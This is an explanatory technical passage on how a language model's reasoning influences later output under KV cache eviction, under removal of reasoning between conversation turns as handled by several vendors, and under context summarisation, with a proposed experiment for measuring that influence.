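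*Back from the Future* (2026) tested eviction on 90 competition problems with Qwen3-8B. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens, but the cache held only 4,096 entries. At this cache size, the paper's own method was the most accurate at 36.7%, only three problems ahead of the next best at 33.3%. The weakest method reached 14.4%. The results also include a figure of 50.0%, presumably for the full cache, so the best method seems to have lost about a quarter of the correct answers.

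The drop in accuracy includes unfinished answers as well as failures to read an earlier step. *Back from the Future* reports that frequent evictions disrupted the reasoning so much that the model often failed to finish within the limit. *AvoKV-E* records accuracy, output length and the number of outputs that reach the maximum length, which helps separate wrong answers from missing ones.

*Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) points out that eviction is irreversible and that early errors can accumulate as the model keeps writing. An evicted token may still influence later predictions, because a position that attended to the "9" before its eviction may have stored it in its own keys and values. If the model had already written "9 × 2 = 18" by then, it can also use the 18 without the original line.

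After eviction, someone who reads the finished text still sees "9 left" and may wrongly assume the model could still attend to it. An experimenter who feeds the same text back to the model with a full cache may overestimate the influence of the evicted lines, because the full cache restores access to them. To avoid this, the rerun has to delete the same cache entries at the same points as the original run.

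### Removing reasoning between turns

A conversation with a model consists of turns, in each of which the user writes a message and the model replies. Within a turn, the model may also call tools, such as a search engine, and continue once it has the results. Before the next turn, the developer's software may remove the reasoning and keep only the visible replies. Documentation from June to November 2026 describes different rules:

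- Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the models that keep reasoning from all earlier turns by default. These include Claude Opus since version 4.5, Sonnet since 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Older Claude models keep only the reasoning from the current turn.
- OpenAI makes earlier reasoning available by default in the GPT-5.6 models but not in the models before them. GPT-6.1 Sol also supports it.
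- Google's *Thought Signatures* explains that from Gemini 3.5 Flash on, models use the reasoning from all earlier turns if the application sends back the encrypted record of it.
- DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* drops the reasoning from an earlier turn unless the model called a tool in that turn.

Switching models can also remove reasoning. According to Anthropic, switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 drops the reasoning from earlier turns, but switching in the opposite direction on Anthropic's own service keeps it. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family.

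Users can't tell from the screen what the model will read. Anthropic shows them at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a separate model, but returns the full reasoning to the original model in encrypted form. Hidden reasoning can therefore affect answers several turns later.

Removing the reasoning from the text erases its influence more completely than evicting its cache entries. The software has to compute new keys and values for everything after the removed text, so the later hidden states no longer contain anything taken directly from the reasoning. The reasoning can then affect later predictions only through the words of the visible replies. If the model replied "She sells 9 eggs for 2 dollars each, so she earns 18 dollars", the 9 is available in the next turn. If it replied only "18 dollars", the model has to work out the 9 again from the user's question, which is easy here.

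Some of the content in a model's reasoning can't be worked out again once it is removed. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number, and the model writes "37" only in its reasoning. If the software then removes the reasoning, nothing left in the conversation determines the number, and the model may answer the next question as if it had chosen 52. Rejected ideas can disappear in the same way, so the model may try them again.

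### Replacing reasoning with a summary

When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context, software can replace it with a summary. In the version Anthropic recommends, the model receives one message containing the summary and the next instruction, with none of the earlier turns or reasoning. Anthropic trains its models on long tasks with this method and reports, without giving figures, that it performs about as well as more elaborate ones for most workloads.

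A summary preserves the influence of a result only if it states the result. "Janet earns 18 dollars a day" keeps the 18 but loses the 9 and the reason for multiplying by 2. Developers can specify what a summary should keep, for example, in Anthropic's case, every stock symbol, position size and stated assumption. The summary may introduce a mistake, which the model can no longer check against the original. Anthropic advises developers not to summarise while the model is waiting for a tool result, so that the model can finish that step with its reasoning intact.

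OpenAI lets developers choose whether a supported model can read reasoning from earlier turns, so an experimenter can test the influence of that reasoning without access to the model's weights. The experimenter can record one conversation, ask the same follow-up question many times under each setting, and compare the answers. The first reply is the same under both settings, so a consistent difference between the answers is an effect of the earlier reasoning beyond what the reply restated. The reasoning is encrypted, so the experimenter can include or omit all of it but can't edit individual sentences.
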